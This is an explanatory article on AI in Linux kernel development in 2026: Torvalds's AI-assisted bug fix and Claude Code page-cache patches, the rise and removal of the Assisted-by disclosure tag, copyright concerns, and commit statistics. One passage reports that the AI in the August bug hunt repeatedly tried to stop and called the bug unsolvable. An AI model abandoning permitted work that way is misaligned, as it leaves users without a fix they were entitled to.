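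The old line matched the comment beside it, which specified that software must round up, so checking one against the other would have revealed no discrepancy. That may be why finding the bug took so many boots. The bug is also a poor match for the crash-repair experiments, because someone had to keep restarting a computer with the right card in it, whereas an agent in those experiments can rerun a reproducer as often as needed.

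The symptom appeared on the login screen, but the patch fixes its cause by correcting a calculation of memory addresses. If Torvalds had accepted the AI's suggestion, the driver's maintainers would have received a report with no fix, much like the ones he complained about in Mumbai.

Prakash thinks Torvalds would have found the bug without AI, only more slowly. Torvalds probably could have, but he spends his days merging other people's work and might not have written 24 debug patches by hand. Prakash reported that the fix would be in Linux 7.3 and that the stable team would also get it for older kernels. Torvalds did not say which AI model he used.

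### Why reading one file from many threads is slow

His second kernel experiment was more ambitious. It concerns the page cache, where the kernel keeps file data in memory so that it doesn't have to fetch the data from disk again. The cache consists of blocks of memory called folios. Each folio has a counter that records how many users it has, and the kernel can't reuse the memory while someone is still reading it. Shutsemau (2025), in *mm/filemap*, lists the steps of an ordinary read:

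1. Find the folio.
2. Add one to its counter.
3. Check that the folio still belongs to the file.
4. Copy the data to the program.
5. Subtract one from the counter.

If a program reads only 16 bytes, the copying takes almost no time, and updating the counter takes up a large part of the total. The update takes longer when several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) read the same folio, because only one processor core can change the counter at a time. The memory that holds it has to move from core to core while the other threads wait. Shutsemau ran 16 threads that each read one byte at a time. They read 27.6 MiB per second from separate 4 KB files but only 11.0 from a shared one.

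*Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Matthew Wilcox, who works on the page cache, raised the problem in 2024 because of a customer's workload. Shutsemau's October 2025 patch, which names Torvalds as co-developer, was an attempt to solve it. With the patch, the kernel would count how often it removed a folio from the file's cache. A reader would note that number, copy up to 1 KB into a temporary buffer, and check the number again. If it had changed, the reader would discard the copy and use the old method.

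On the shared 4 KB file, this made one-byte reads 2.8 times as fast. The gain was 15% on a shared 1 MB file, where the threads don't all need the same folio at once. Compiling a kernel, a more realistic job, took 60.6 seconds instead of 61.3, an improvement of just over 1%.

Memory developer Hugh Dickins objected that the method fundamentally changed what the page cache code could assume. In his reply on 27 October 2025, Torvalds was surprised that people found this scary. He considered the existing code "much *much* more subtle", since it may change the counter of a page that the kernel has already reassigned. David Hildenbrand, another memory developer, wanted to wait and change how the kernel frees folios instead. Torvalds answered him the same day, after tracing the existing code back to a commit from July 2008.

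### The eight patches of October 2026

A year later, Torvalds tried something close to what Hildenbrand had asked for. His commit of 10 October 2026 describes eight patches that use Read-Copy-Update (RCU), an existing kernel mechanism. Under RCU, a thread marks the beginning and end of its read without writing to a shared counter. When a folio leaves the cache, the kernel waits to reuse its memory until every thread that might still be reading it has finished. This eliminates steps 2 and 5 but leaves some memory idle for a moment.

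In the commit message, quoted in Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup* (2026), Torvalds credits Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with producing the code, the test programs, a review and the first draft of the message, all "under my direction". Torvalds ran the measurements. The message gives much more detail about who did what than an Assisted-by tag alone would.

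He tested the patches on a laptop with four cores and two threads per core. All threads repeatedly read 16 bytes from the same cached file.

| Threads | Million reads per second, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 8 | nearly 9 |
| 4, on separate cores | 9–12 | 25–26 |
| 8 | about 10 | 30–33 |

Before the patches, eight threads together completed only slightly more reads than one thread could alone in the same time. Each read took about 800 nanoseconds with eight threads, compared with 125 with one. The patches cut the eight-thread time to roughly 250 nanoseconds. The improvement for a single thread was modest because it had no other threads to wait for.

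### Three times as fast, or 23 times?

The laptop figures work out to a gain of a little over threefold, but Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* and Developpez.com's *Malgré les réticences, Linus Torvalds publie son premier correctif* both put a 23-fold gain in their headlines. Both also called the series his first AI-assisted patch, although the August fix came earlier.

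The two numbers needn't conflict, because the ratio should grow with the number of cores. Extra cores add almost nothing in this test with the old code, whereas the new code lets each core work more or less independently. A server with a few dozen cores could plausibly reach a ratio of 23, but a four-core laptop could not.

Neither number is a good measure of the effect on ordinary programs, which do more than read the same few bytes. If a web server spends 5% of its time on such reads, making them three times as fast saves 3.3% of its time, and making them 23 times as fast saves 4.8%. Developpez.com also expects a much smaller effect in practice, mainly on servers. The 1% that Shutsemau measured for compiling a kernel is probably a better guide for most users than either number, even though his patch used a different method.

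The laptop test also favoured the patches in some ways. Torvalds had switched off some of the kernel security protections that can slow down every request a program makes to the kernel. With them on, the counter would account for a smaller share of the time each read takes. The data was always in the cache, so the test didn't measure the work the patches add when it isn't. Repeatedly reading one small file also puts no pressure on memory, so the test can't show what happens when the kernel urgently needs the memory that RCU is holding back.

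Torvalds listed many of these problems himself, along with possible regressions and compatibility concerns. His list came from Claude Code's review of code it had written, so the memory developers who questioned the 2025 patch would be a more independent check.

Torvalds put the series in a separate branch of his repository, with "with-llm" in the branch name, and gave no target release. On 13 October, Golberg (2026) reported in *Le créateur de Linux a utilisé Claude Code* that Torvalds had not merged any of it. Linux 7.3 came out five days later, too soon to include a change like this.

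### What he said in Prague

The commit is dated one day after Open Source Summit Europe, which the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Summit + Embedded Linux Conference Europe 2026 Schedule* (2026) lists for 7 to 9 October in Prague. Torvalds told Hohndel there that he used to think AI wasn't very good but had changed his mind. Rudra reports that AI makes programming more enjoyable for Torvalds and works well as long as people treat it as a tool.

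His example was another guitar-pedal project. InternetUA's *Творець Linux Лінус Торвальдс пояснив свій підхід до використання ШІ* (2026) reports that he had written an interface in C for a device with a small screen. He wanted a more modern interface but didn't want to work in Java, so he had an AI write it and used his existing code to correct its first results. "I use AI to do the things that I'm bad at," he said.

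That describes AudioNoise very well but the page cache patches rather badly. Torvalds had co-developed the previous attempt at reading files from the page cache, so few people can be better placed to judge such code. He used the AI there for work he could have done himself.

He again defended vibe coding for newcomers, this time as "a wonderful way to find joy in programming". He argued that a beginner's small project can seem worthless next to polished modern software. In *Linux founder Linus Torvalds says AI is a “gateway drug” into programming*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that Torvalds called AI a "gateway drug" into programming but advised caution in serious work.

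On the kernel, Torvalds repeated his Mumbai complaints about false reports and patches that don't fix the underlying problem, according to InternetUA. He thought the main limit was how many changes people could check properly without exhausting themselves.

### Better tools, a new opinion or an expert at the keyboard

Torvalds had said in Mumbai that LLMs "have not been at that level yet" for kernel-level fixes. About nine weeks later, he published a kernel fix that an LLM had helped him find. The tools may have improved, he may have changed his mind, or the result may have depended on who was using the tool.

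The crash-repair experiments show that the tools clearly improved over the longer run. No one could have relied on a 2024 model to write eight patches to the page cache. But the August case is weak evidence that the tools improved sharply over the summer, because nobody knows which model Torvalds used or whether one from June would have done as well. The AI also tried to stop several times. On its own, it would have produced a report instead of a fix, which is roughly what one would expect from his Mumbai remark.

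The October series is stronger evidence that the tools are useful, because Claude Code wrote most of it and the result ran well enough to measure. But the series is an optimisation, so its author could measure whether it worked, which is seldom possible with a fix for a subtle bug. Wilcox had identified the problem and Hildenbrand had suggested the general approach, so the LLM didn't have to come up with either.

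His opinion of AI seems to have changed little over these months. In November 2025 he told kernel developers, "It's just another tool, guys," according to Brown (2027) in *Zack's Kernel News*. TechRadar's *'AI is a great tool, but it's a tool'* reports that in May 2026 he said he loved the tools but that they were causing "pain points". In Prague he said much the same. His own use of AI changed more. By September, Brown writes, he was mentioning his use of LLMs for kernel work in a discussion of sparse, a C code checker he had last worked on in earnest 20 years earlier.

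Torvalds's expertise probably explains most of the difference between his own patches and the ones he complained about. He insisted on finding a cause when the AI called the bug unsolvable, while a beginner would have had little reason to overrule it. He also knew the arguments about the page cache from a year earlier.

Lorenzo Stoakes, who had argued with Torvalds about AI slop, had a similar experience. He used an LLM to find out why compiling the kernel took so long and to speed it up. One kind of full build became up to 36% faster, and builds after a small change became up to about 70% faster, according to Linux Magazine's *AI Fixes Linux Bottlenecks Using “Hideous” Code*. The generated code worked, but Stoakes had the experience to see that it needed a lot of rework.

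Experts chose to publish these successes, and neither man has counted the sessions that produced nothing useful. Torvalds also decides what goes into mainline, an advantage other contributors lack. The page cache series will be a better test of AI-written kernel code if he submits it for review, because he will then also have to convince Dickins, Hildenbrand and the other memory developers.

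## The rule that contributors disclose AI help

In the commit message for his page cache patches, Torvalds described in detail what Claude Code had done. For most of 2026, the kernel's rules required every contributor who used AI to disclose it much more briefly, in a line with the Assisted-by tag. Many left the line out, and in October senior developers agreed at a meeting to drop the requirement.

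### A patch written entirely by an LLM

The rule goes back to a June 2025 talk at Open Source Summit North America, where kernel developer Sasha Levin said that an LLM had written an entire patch, including the commit message, that was merged under his name in Linux 6.15. He had only reviewed and tested it, as Corbet (2025) reported in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*.

The patch moved code from one set of hash-table functions to another. A hash table sorts data into numbered slots so that a program can find it quickly. The old code gave the number of slots, 128, but the new functions take the exponent of a power of two, so the LLM wrote 7, because 2⁷ is 128. It also removed a step that the change had made unnecessary. Levin thought LLMs were good at small, well-defined jobs like this one but could not be asked to write a new device driver.

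The patch seems to have been fine, but Levin hadn't told the maintainer who accepted it that an LLM wrote it. Readers of Corbet's article disagreed about whether Levin should have. One argued that developers don't disclose which text editor they use, and that only the correctness of the patch matters. Another, excors, answered that reviewers look for the mistakes that well-meaning people make. A person is unlikely to invent a set of functions and then call them in tidy, well-documented code, but an LLM might. A reviewer who doesn't expect this could miss it or waste time trying to make sense of it.

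### Choosing a tag

Corbet's *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (2025) describes two proposals that followed within weeks. David Alan Gilbert suggested a Generated-by tag for LLMs and for older tools such as Coccinelle, which makes the same mechanical change in many places. Levin wanted to use Co-developed-by, which normally credits a human co-author. David Hildenbrand and Konstantin Ryabitsev thought Assisted-by would suit an LLM better, and by 9 August Levin was using that name in his proposal.

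Some developers wanted to decide first whether to accept AI-assisted patches at all. Vlastimil Babka called Levin's proposal "premature" because it gave instructions to AI tools before the project had any rules for the people using them. Kees Cook argued that a ban would be unrealistic and unenforceable. Mark Brown expected people to use LLMs whatever the policy said, so he preferred to encourage them to be open about it.

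They also disagreed about where to put the information. Ryabitsev preferred the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches, which normally doesn't become part of the kernel's history. Jakub Kicinski agreed the information mattered only during review. But a tag stays in the commit, and Cook came to see that as an advantage because the project might one day need to find every patch written with a particular tool's help. Steve Rostedt hoped tags would reveal patterns in the bugs a tool introduced. In 2025 the majority favored a permanent record.

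On 10 November 2025, in a discussion of guidelines that Dave Hansen had drafted in *[PATCH] [v2] Documentation*, Torvalds wrote that the disclosure rule should cover tools in general rather than AI in particular. Under such a rule, contributors would say when a patch is tool-assisted and explain how they used the tool.

### The rule in Linux 7.0

Maintainers discussed the question at the Maintainers Summit in Tokyo in December 2025. *Toward a policy for machine-learning tools in kernel development*, Lifeboat Foundation's repost of the opening of LWN's report, includes Levin's summary of what developers already agreed on: a person must be accountable for every patch, patches made without any human involvement are unwelcome, maintainers may refuse machine-generated contributions, and contributors should disclose their tools "in some manner". Levin promised to write this down but did not commit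 to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

Levin (2025) posted the text in *[PATCH] docs* on 23 December. Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied that he would apply it if nobody screamed. About two weeks later he added, under Levin's patch, "Nobody screamed ... applied, thanks." The document shipped with Linux 7.0 and gave this example of the new tag:

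```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The line names the AI tool and its model version, followed by any specialised analysis tools. Contributors were to leave out compilers, editors and other basic tools. The project's main guide for contributors warned that failure to disclose "may impede the acceptance of your work".

It wasn't always clear when the rule applied. In March 2026, Theodore Ts'o had an AI reviewer check a commit at his workplace. It flagged several possible problems, and he wrote a patch himself to address them, quoting the AI in the commit message. He asked on the mailing list whether this called for the tag, given the big difference between an AI that finds a possible problem and one that writes the code. Levin suggested Reported-by, which the project already used for syzbot.

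In January, Torvalds had predicted one limit of any such rule when he told Lorenzo Stoakes that people who send slop won't label it. "The documentation is for good actors," Torvalds wrote. But many of the good actors didn't add the tag either, which turned out to be the bigger problem.

### July 2026: a shorter tag or no tag

On 1 July, Christian Brauner asked why the project needed to know which assistant a contributor had used. He thought the kernel's history was turning into free advertising for AI companies and their proprietary models. Corbet remembered two reasons from the original discussions. The project could find the commits a particular LLM had helped write if a court ruled against that LLM over copyright, or if it turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security bug. Corbet couldn't guess whether either would prove useful.

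The next day, Jeff Layton posted a patch to delete the requirement. He repeated the point about advertising, and added that many people didn't follow the rule and that it wasn't clear what the data was for.

Greg Kroah-Hartman wanted to keep the tag because he reviewed a patch differently if an LLM had helped with it. He didn't care about statistics or the model's name. If he suspected that someone had left the tag out, he could ask, and if they lied, "that's on them". Laurent Pinchart also used the information to decide how to review a patch and how urgently, but he didn't need a tag as long as he could read the information when the patch arrived. Layton, as quoted in a message from Pinchart, proposed putting it in the cover letter or, for a single patch, in the space for comments that Git discards. Contributors could also explain there how they had used the LLM.

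Several developers thought this mattered more than whether someone had used an LLM at all. In a message that Hildenbrand sent on 2 July, his examples ranged from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Ryabitsev had already taught an AI agent to add such notes by itself:

```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

Knowing what an LLM did helps a reviewer more than knowing which model it was. Code needs no special treatment if the LLM only translated the message, but a design that came from an LLM needs close review. Hildenbrand's last example was a joke, though, and contributors who have no clue what they are doing are unlikely to admit it.

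Mauro Carvalho Chehab didn't think any version of the tag would help. He could usually recognise a bad AI patch by its useless comments, randomly renamed variables and literary style. He suggested that Sashiko might be taught to flag AI-written patches, which would probably be more reliable than asking people to flag them. Chehab also wanted to forbid contributors from sending an AI's output unchanged, except for trivial changes such as corrected typos. His method would miss an AI patch that someone had edited well, though he might not mind, because all he wanted was a proper patch.

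Brauner would have preferred to abolish the general rule and let each subsystem make its own. As a milder step, he had written a patch that shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". On 22 July, Corbet (2026) reposted it in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* to check that people agreed, because he was nervous about setting policy himself. Corbet said that at least one maintainer had been removing the tags before accepting patches, and asked whether the change would stop this. By September the short form was in the Linux kernel documentation.

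The compromise removed the advertising, but also both of the original reasons for the tag, because a commit marked "LLM" can't be traced to a model that a court has ruled against or one that tends to make a certain mistake. Only Kroah-Hartman's reason remained, and he needed the information before a merge, when a cover letter would work just as well.

### How many commits carried the tag

Corbet found the tag on 706 commits in 7.2-rc1, about 5% of the total. LWN later counted 1,884 tagged commits in the 7.3 cycle up to its seventh release candidate, about 10%, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). The share roughly doubled in one cycle, possibly because developers used LLMs more. But the July argument had also reminded everyone of the rule, and the shorter tag may have persuaded some developers who disliked the advertising to start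 using it.

Both figures certainly underestimate AI use. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash. The figures also omit any tags that maintainers removed before the merge. At first the kernel's script for checking patches didn't recognise the tag, and Levin (2026) posted a correction in *[PATCH v2] checkpatch* only in March. However, a few of the tagged commits may have involved no LLM, because the rule in the main guide covered "any sort of advanced coding tool".

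Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics subsystem, guessed in October that roughly 90% of contributors now used LLMs. A share of contributors can't be compared directly with a share of commits. But if 90% of contributors used an LLM for half of their patches, and everyone sent the same number of patches, 45% of commits should have had the tag. With 10% tagged, more than three quarters of the AI-assisted commits would be untagged.

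### The decision in Prague

The next Maintainers Summit, an invitation-only meeting of about 30 developers, took place in Prague on 8 October 2026. Corbet said, as he had in July, that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit using AI, and he worried that a compulsory tag might scare them away from the tools. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful, but most of the others there did not. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a Not-assisted-by tag, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. Such a tag would probably be even less reliable, because people would have a reason to add it falsely.

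Levin, who had written the rule, posted a patch to remove it the next day. Kroah-Hartman now supported the removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Pinchart argued in the same thread that the project still needed clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignored them.

On 13 October, Torvalds sarcastically told Pinchart to stop using compilers and write his patches in assembly language. According to Linuxiac, he wrote that the project would not make "stupid rules" against using tools for particular jobs, and that contributors had to understand what they submitted, whatever tools they used. This is a good argument against a ban, but according to Linux Stans, Pinchart wanted another way for people to disclose AI use, which Torvalds himself had asked for in November 2025. Requiring people to understand their code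 also doesn't help a reviewer know which kinds of mistakes to look for.

On 15 October, Posch reported that the kernel had dropped the requirement, but Linuxiac noted a day later that Levin's patch had not yet been merged. By 5 November, the AI policy in the Linux kernel documentation no longer had a section on attribution, and its bug-finding procedure no longer included the instruction for AI assistants to add the tag.

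### What contributors must still do

The rest of the policy is unchanged. All code must be compatible with GPL-2.0-only, meaning version 2 of the GPL without the option of using a later version. An AI must not add a Signed-off-by line, because only a person can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. That person must review all the AI-generated code, make sure its licence is acceptable, sign off on the patch and take full responsibility for it.

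Contributors should also disclose AI help in ordinary words. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which grew out of Hansen's draft, covers patches in which a tool wrote "a meaningful amount" of the content. It exempts spelling corrections, autocompletion and mechanical variable renaming. For everything else, contributors should say which tools they used, which parts these affected and how they tested the result. If a short prompt produced most of the code, they should include the prompt. Linuxiac reports that Levin's patch did not change these guidelines.

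Under the guidelines, contributors should include this information in cover letters and changelogs (commit messages). According to LWN's report, which LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes, the developers in Prague agreed that maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, but that disclosing it in the cover letter is enough.

The maintainer decides how to handle a patch made with AI help. She can treat it like any other, ask for more tests, give it lower priority than human-written work, or reject it, as Kroah-Hartman does in drivers/staging. Levin's patch for Linux 6.15 would probably still be acceptable, since he had reviewed and tested it, but he would have to mention that an LLM wrote it.

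### Two copyright problems

An LLM may reproduce code that the kernel has no right to use. At the 2025 summit, Rostedt said that LLM-generated code might raise legal concerns that other tools don't. Kroah-Hartman answered that the Signed-off-by process should cover the legal side. That process establishes who is responsible for a patch, but not what was in the model's training data. Rostedt agreed that the submitter was responsible, but wondered what would happen if a court ruled, years after the kernel had accepted code from a model, that the model violated copyright. The project would then face a big clean-up. As Corbet pointed out in 2025, contributors are probably no better than maintainers at judging the copyright status of LLM output. When someone asked Levin about copyright after his talk that June, he said he hadn't really thought about it and assumed he was free to use the code.

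One of Corbet's readers, cyphar, argued that nobody can validly sign off on LLM-written code, because none of the options in the certificate fits it. The objection is stronger for a patch that an LLM wrote entirely than for one that the contributor has reworked, since the first option requires only that the contributor wrote part of it. The kernel's policy treats a human signature as sufficient in both cases.

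The other problem is that LLM output may have no copyright owner. The GPL works through copyright, so someone must hold the copyright in a piece of code to enforce the licence on it. LPAR, a blog critical of the decision in Prague, argues that AI-generated work has no copyright protection in the United States, and quotes the US Copyright Office's guidance that applicants should claim only the portions a person wrote. Without the tag, it says, no one can tell which portions a person wrote, and companies will be able to ignore the GPL.

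This goes too far for the kernel as it is today. People wrote most of its code before LLMs could have helped, and newer additions don't remove that code's protection. The tag wouldn't have met the requirement either, because it never showed which lines in a patch came from an LLM. But the problem will grow with the share of AI-written code, and LPAR concedes that the courts haven't settled the law.

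### What researchers lose

In September 2026, Torvalds joked that AI was to blame for the unusually large second release candidate of Linux 7.3. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel already had a tag for disclosing AI help, which could have been used to check. But because so many contributors ignored the disclosure rule, counting the tagged patches would have given only a minimum for the number made with AI help.

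Researchers might also have used the tag to learn whether AI-assisted patches contain more bugs than others. They could have used Fixes tags to work out how often commits with an Assisted-by tag later needed a fix. They would have had few other ways to test Torvalds's doubts about AI-written kernel code on such a scale.

Missing tags would have distorted that comparison too. Suppose half of 10,000 commits involve an LLM, and 4% of these introduce a bug, compared with 2% of the rest. Contributors tag only 1,000 of the 5,000 AI-assisted commits. If the tagged commits are typical, 4% of them introduce a bug, compared with 2.9% of the other 9,000, which include the 4,000 untagged AI-assisted commits. AI-assisted commits are twice as likely as the rest to introduce a bug, but tagged commits appear only about 40% more likely to do so than untagged ones. If the people who follow the rule are more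 careful than average, so that only 2.5% of their tagged commits introduce a bug, the tagged commits will look safer than the others.

So the tags were poor data, but their replacement will be harder to use. Existing tags will stay in the kernel's history. For newer commits, researchers can search the cover letters in the public mailing-list archives, but they will have to match each letter to its commits and interpret what the contributor wrote. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen authors might work better, because respondents wouldn't have to fear a backlash. On 8 November, Torvalds (2026) wrote in *Linux 7.4-rc2* that AI fixes were behind much of the new release candidate, and that he would stop repeating this because "we can just take it for granted".

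## The growth of kernel releases in 2026

Torvalds had been offering AI as an explanation for the size of releases for about six months when he decided in November to stop mentioning it in his announcements. The growth is easy to show, but how much of it AI caused is much less certain, and Torvalds has given several answers.

### Counting commits the same way

Some counts of kernel commits include merge commits. Git records a merge commit to join two histories when a maintainer pulls in somebody else's tree, and it usually changes no code of its own. LWN excludes merge commits and counted 13,412 commits in the merge window for Linux 7.2. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) cites higher counts by the news site Phoronix for the next two windows, with 16,267 commits for 7.3 and 19,671 for 7.4, the most since at least 2011.

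Phoronix counted 20,260 commits in the whole 7.3 cycle, while the figure reported at the release was 18,765. Phoronix's counts probably include merge commits, which would explain the difference of about 7%.

The figures for Linux 6.7 are harder to reconcile. LWN counted 15,418 non-merge commits in the 6.7 merge window, but Phoronix lists 7.3 as the record before 7.4. If Phoronix includes merge commits, the 6.7 window can have had at most about 850 of them, or 5% of its total. This is possible because 2,800 of the window's commits were the accumulated history of the bcachefs file system, which may have contained few merges.

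In the table, an asterisk marks counts that probably include merge commits, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Release | Merge window | Whole cycle | Commits with Fixes tags | First-time contributors | Torvalds on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | under 13,412 | 14,251 | – | 489 | chance, or delayed work |
| 7.1 | under 13,412 | – | – | – | "probably due to AI tooling" |
| 7.2 | 13,412 | – | 29% | – | review by AI tools |
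| 7.3 | 16,267* | 18,765 | – | 807 | "might be just random" |
| 7.4 | 19,671* | in progress | – | – | mainly AI |

The limits for 7.0 and 7.1 follow from LWN's statement that the 7.2 window was the busiest since 6.7. Without merge commits, the 7.4 window probably had between 18,200 and 18,700 commits, over a third more than the 7.2 window. Comparing the 7.4 count of 19,671, which includes merge commits, with the 7.2 count of 13,412, which excludes them, would overstate the increase at 47%.

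Torvalds said the 7.4 merge window had almost 20,000 commits, compared with the usual 15,000 or so. His figure for a usual window is high, since even the busy 7.2 window would have had only about 14,300 commits with merge commits included.

The growth reported in May 2026, about 20%, looks slightly high for complete releases. Corbet called the 14,251 commits in 7.0 "a fairly typical number". A 20% increase would have brought 7.1 to about 17,100 commits, including more than 3,700 after the merge window. Those later commits would have made up 22% of the cycle's total, a larger share than in any of the older releases for which LWN published both counts. The estimate may have been for the release candidates, or may have compared 7.0 with an unusually quiet release.

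### More people, each doing about as much

Between Linux 7.0 and 7.3, the number of developers rose by 28%, from 2,362 to 3,021, almost as fast as the number of commits, which rose by 32%. The average developer contributed 6.0 commits to 7.0 and 6.2 to 7.3. *Some 6.6 development statistics* (Corbet, 2023) lists 14,069 commits from 1,978 developers for Linux 6.6, an average of 7.1 each.

If AI had mainly made experienced kernel developers faster, this average should have risen. Newcomers could hide such a speedup, because they typically send only one or two patches and so lower the average. But most of the growth evidently came with additional people.

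Many of the developers were first-time contributors. *Some 4.12 development statistics* (Corbet, 2017) reports that Linux 4.12 set a record with 334 of them. Linux 6.6 had 249, a normal number for the time, who made up 13% of its developers. Linux 7.0 had 489, or 21% of its developers, and 7.3 had 807, or 27%.

Corbet thought quite a few of the newcomers to 7.0 were likely using LLMs to find bugs and write patches they couldn't have produced alone, though he called this guesswork. The number of newcomers had been rising since Linux 6.14, in early 2025, well before the change that Torvalds dates to the end of that year. A reader, beckmi, pointed out that an LLM can also explain the kernel's source code to a beginner. Someone who learned that way might write a patch unaided that wouldn't exist without AI.

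### How Torvalds's explanation changed

Torvalds didn't blame AI at first. He was unhappy with the size of 7.0-rc2 and hoped it was "random timing noise", according to LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.0-rc2* (2026). Neowin's *Why the Linux 7.0 development cycle is off to a volatile start* reports that he also suspected a backlog, since the previous cycle had run a week longer than usual. Things then calmed down, but LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.0-rc5* (2026) quotes him as saying that rc5 was still a bit larger than past rc5s.

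LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026) reports that Torvalds saw a continuing pattern of extra patches with that release candidate, in May, and that he thought it was "probably due to AI tooling". He thought the pattern had begun with 7.0. Corbet's total for 7.0 doesn't show this pattern, but Torvalds may have been judging by the release candidates. Later in May, he complained about "pointless" late fixes, some prompted by AI reviews.

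By August, Torvalds seemed resigned to large release candidates. The sixth release candidate of 7.2 had more commits than any rc6 in years, and rc7 contained more than 400 fixes from over 230 people, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. Torvalds called this "the new normal" and attributed many of the fixes to review by AI tools.

His reluctance makes sense because any fix can introduce a bug, and a late one gets little testing before the release. According to Google's figures, 2.2% of commits in 7.2 needed a correction within two months. At that rate, about nine of the 400 fixes in rc7 would need fixing. Trivial patches probably need correcting less often than average, but they also bring less benefit.

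Some of the fixes were important. Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates* quotes Phoronix's list for rc7, which includes a fix for silent data loss in the Btrfs file system. Another fix removed a race that had for eight years let the kernel use memory after releasing it. It would be hard to tell the people who found such a bug to wait another two months.

TechRadar concluded that AI was finding the bugs while people wrote the fixes. Torvalds credited AI with the reviews but didn't say whether people or AI had written the patches, and by then some contributors were submitting fixes written by LLMs. His August remark is therefore evidence that AI review creates work, but it is little help in judging how much of the patch writing AI did.

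In September Torvalds joked that everyone would blame AI for the size of 7.3-rc2, though it "might be just random". TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* counted 615 commits from 292 contributors in the release candidate. About a fifth of the patch was tooling, mostly tests. TNW suggested waiting a week for rc3, and said the serious explanation from August was right if rc3 was also heavy in the same places. A heavy rc3 would have been evidence against pure chance, but it couldn't have shown that AI was the cause.

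When the 7.4 merge window closed on 1 November, Torvalds again gave AI as the main reason for the growth. He said it had led to many bug fixes and had suggested patches that people often rewrote. He preferred to get this work in the merge window rather than as late fixes, and hoped it was becoming a normal part of development. Rudra reports that Torvalds also attributed a small part of the growth to the expectation that 7.4 would get long-term support.

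Torvalds was explaining different things in these answers, so they conflict less than they seem to. One week's release candidate can easily be large by chance, because its size depends on which maintainers send their work that week, but several large merge windows in a row need another explanation.

### Could it be ordinary variation?

The number of commits per kernel release varied a lot before LLMs could have had much effect. Corbet (2025), in *Development statistics for the 6.15 kernel*, reports 11,003 commits for 6.14, the slowest cycle since 2015, and 14,612 for 6.15. This 33% rise in a single cycle is slightly larger than the rise from 7.0 to 7.3.

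Linux 7.3 had far more commits than a normal release, whereas 6.15 had only returned to the normal level. *5.3 Kernel development cycle statistics* (Corbet, 2019) lists ten releases from 2018 and 2019, which averaged about 13,750 commits. The largest had 14,866. Linux 7.0 was well within the range of those releases, but Linux 7.3 had 26% more commits than the largest of them.

Phoronix also found that each merge window since 7.0 was larger than the one before. If the sizes of five windows were random and independent, they would be in ascending order only once in 120 times. This and two record windows in a row make chance a poor explanation for the trend.

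The late fixes are less unusual as a share of all commits. About 18 to 20% of the commits in 7.3 came after the merge window, depending on how many merge commits Phoronix counted. In *Statistics from the 3.7 development cycle* (Corbet, 2012), the share for releases 3.0 to 3.6 ranges from 13 to 20% and averages 16%. Practices have changed since then, but these figures suggest that Torvalds's release candidates are so big mainly because the whole kernel process has grown, and partly because of a modest shift towards late work.

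### The long-term release and other explanations

The stable team maintains a few kernels for years, and companies build products on them. Developers who expect the next kernel to be one of these long-term releases have a reason to hurry, because a feature that misses it may not reach many users for another year.

This could have enlarged the 7.4 window, but it can't explain the growth in 7.2 and 7.3. Earlier long-term releases suggest that the effect is mostly small. Linux 4.19 had 14,043 commits, about 3% above the average of the releases just before and after it, and Linux 6.6 had a typical total. But Linux 4.9, also a long-term release, held the record for commits in 2017. If the effect on 7.4 was around 3%, it accounts for about a seventh of the 21% increase over the 7.3 window.

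The 7.4 merge window lasted the usual two weeks, so a longer window doesn't explain the record total. *Linux 7.4 abre su merge window con 6.753 cambios integrados* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that Torvalds was leaving on a family holiday and considered adding a week. By 24 October he had merged 6,753 non-merge commits, so well over half of the record total arrived in the last eight or nine days.

Torvalds's travels enlarged 7.4-rc2. He wrote that he had received a set of scripted changes for the merge window but left them until afterwards. The changes came from Coccinelle, an older tool, rather than an LLM, and touched thousands of files, generally changing one or two lines in each.

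Line counts are even less useful than commit counts for judging how busy developers were. About a third of the 7.4 patch was AMD graphics headers, files that list the hardware's registers. They add a huge number of lines but hardly any commits.

### What the Fixes tags suggest

Developers rushing to get features into 7.4, the expected long-term release, would mostly send new code, whereas AI review would prompt many small fixes. Fixes tags are one way to distinguish the two kinds of commits.

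On 3 August 2026, the kernel developer Tony Luck reported that 29% of non-merge commits in the 7.2 cycle had a Fixes tag, a new high, and asked whether AI bots were to blame. His figure comes from *Torvalds Concedes the Review Layer to AI* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, a company that sells AI code review. The figure fits Torvalds's explanation from the same month, but without comparable figures for the other 2026 releases, it doesn't show whether the share rose along with the number of commits.

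The share can also rise even if the number of fixes doesn't. The kernel's procedure for AI assistants includes adding a Fixes tag, which many people forget when they fix a bug by hand. A project that replaced 100 untagged human fixes with 100 tagged AI fixes would appear to be fixing more bugs.

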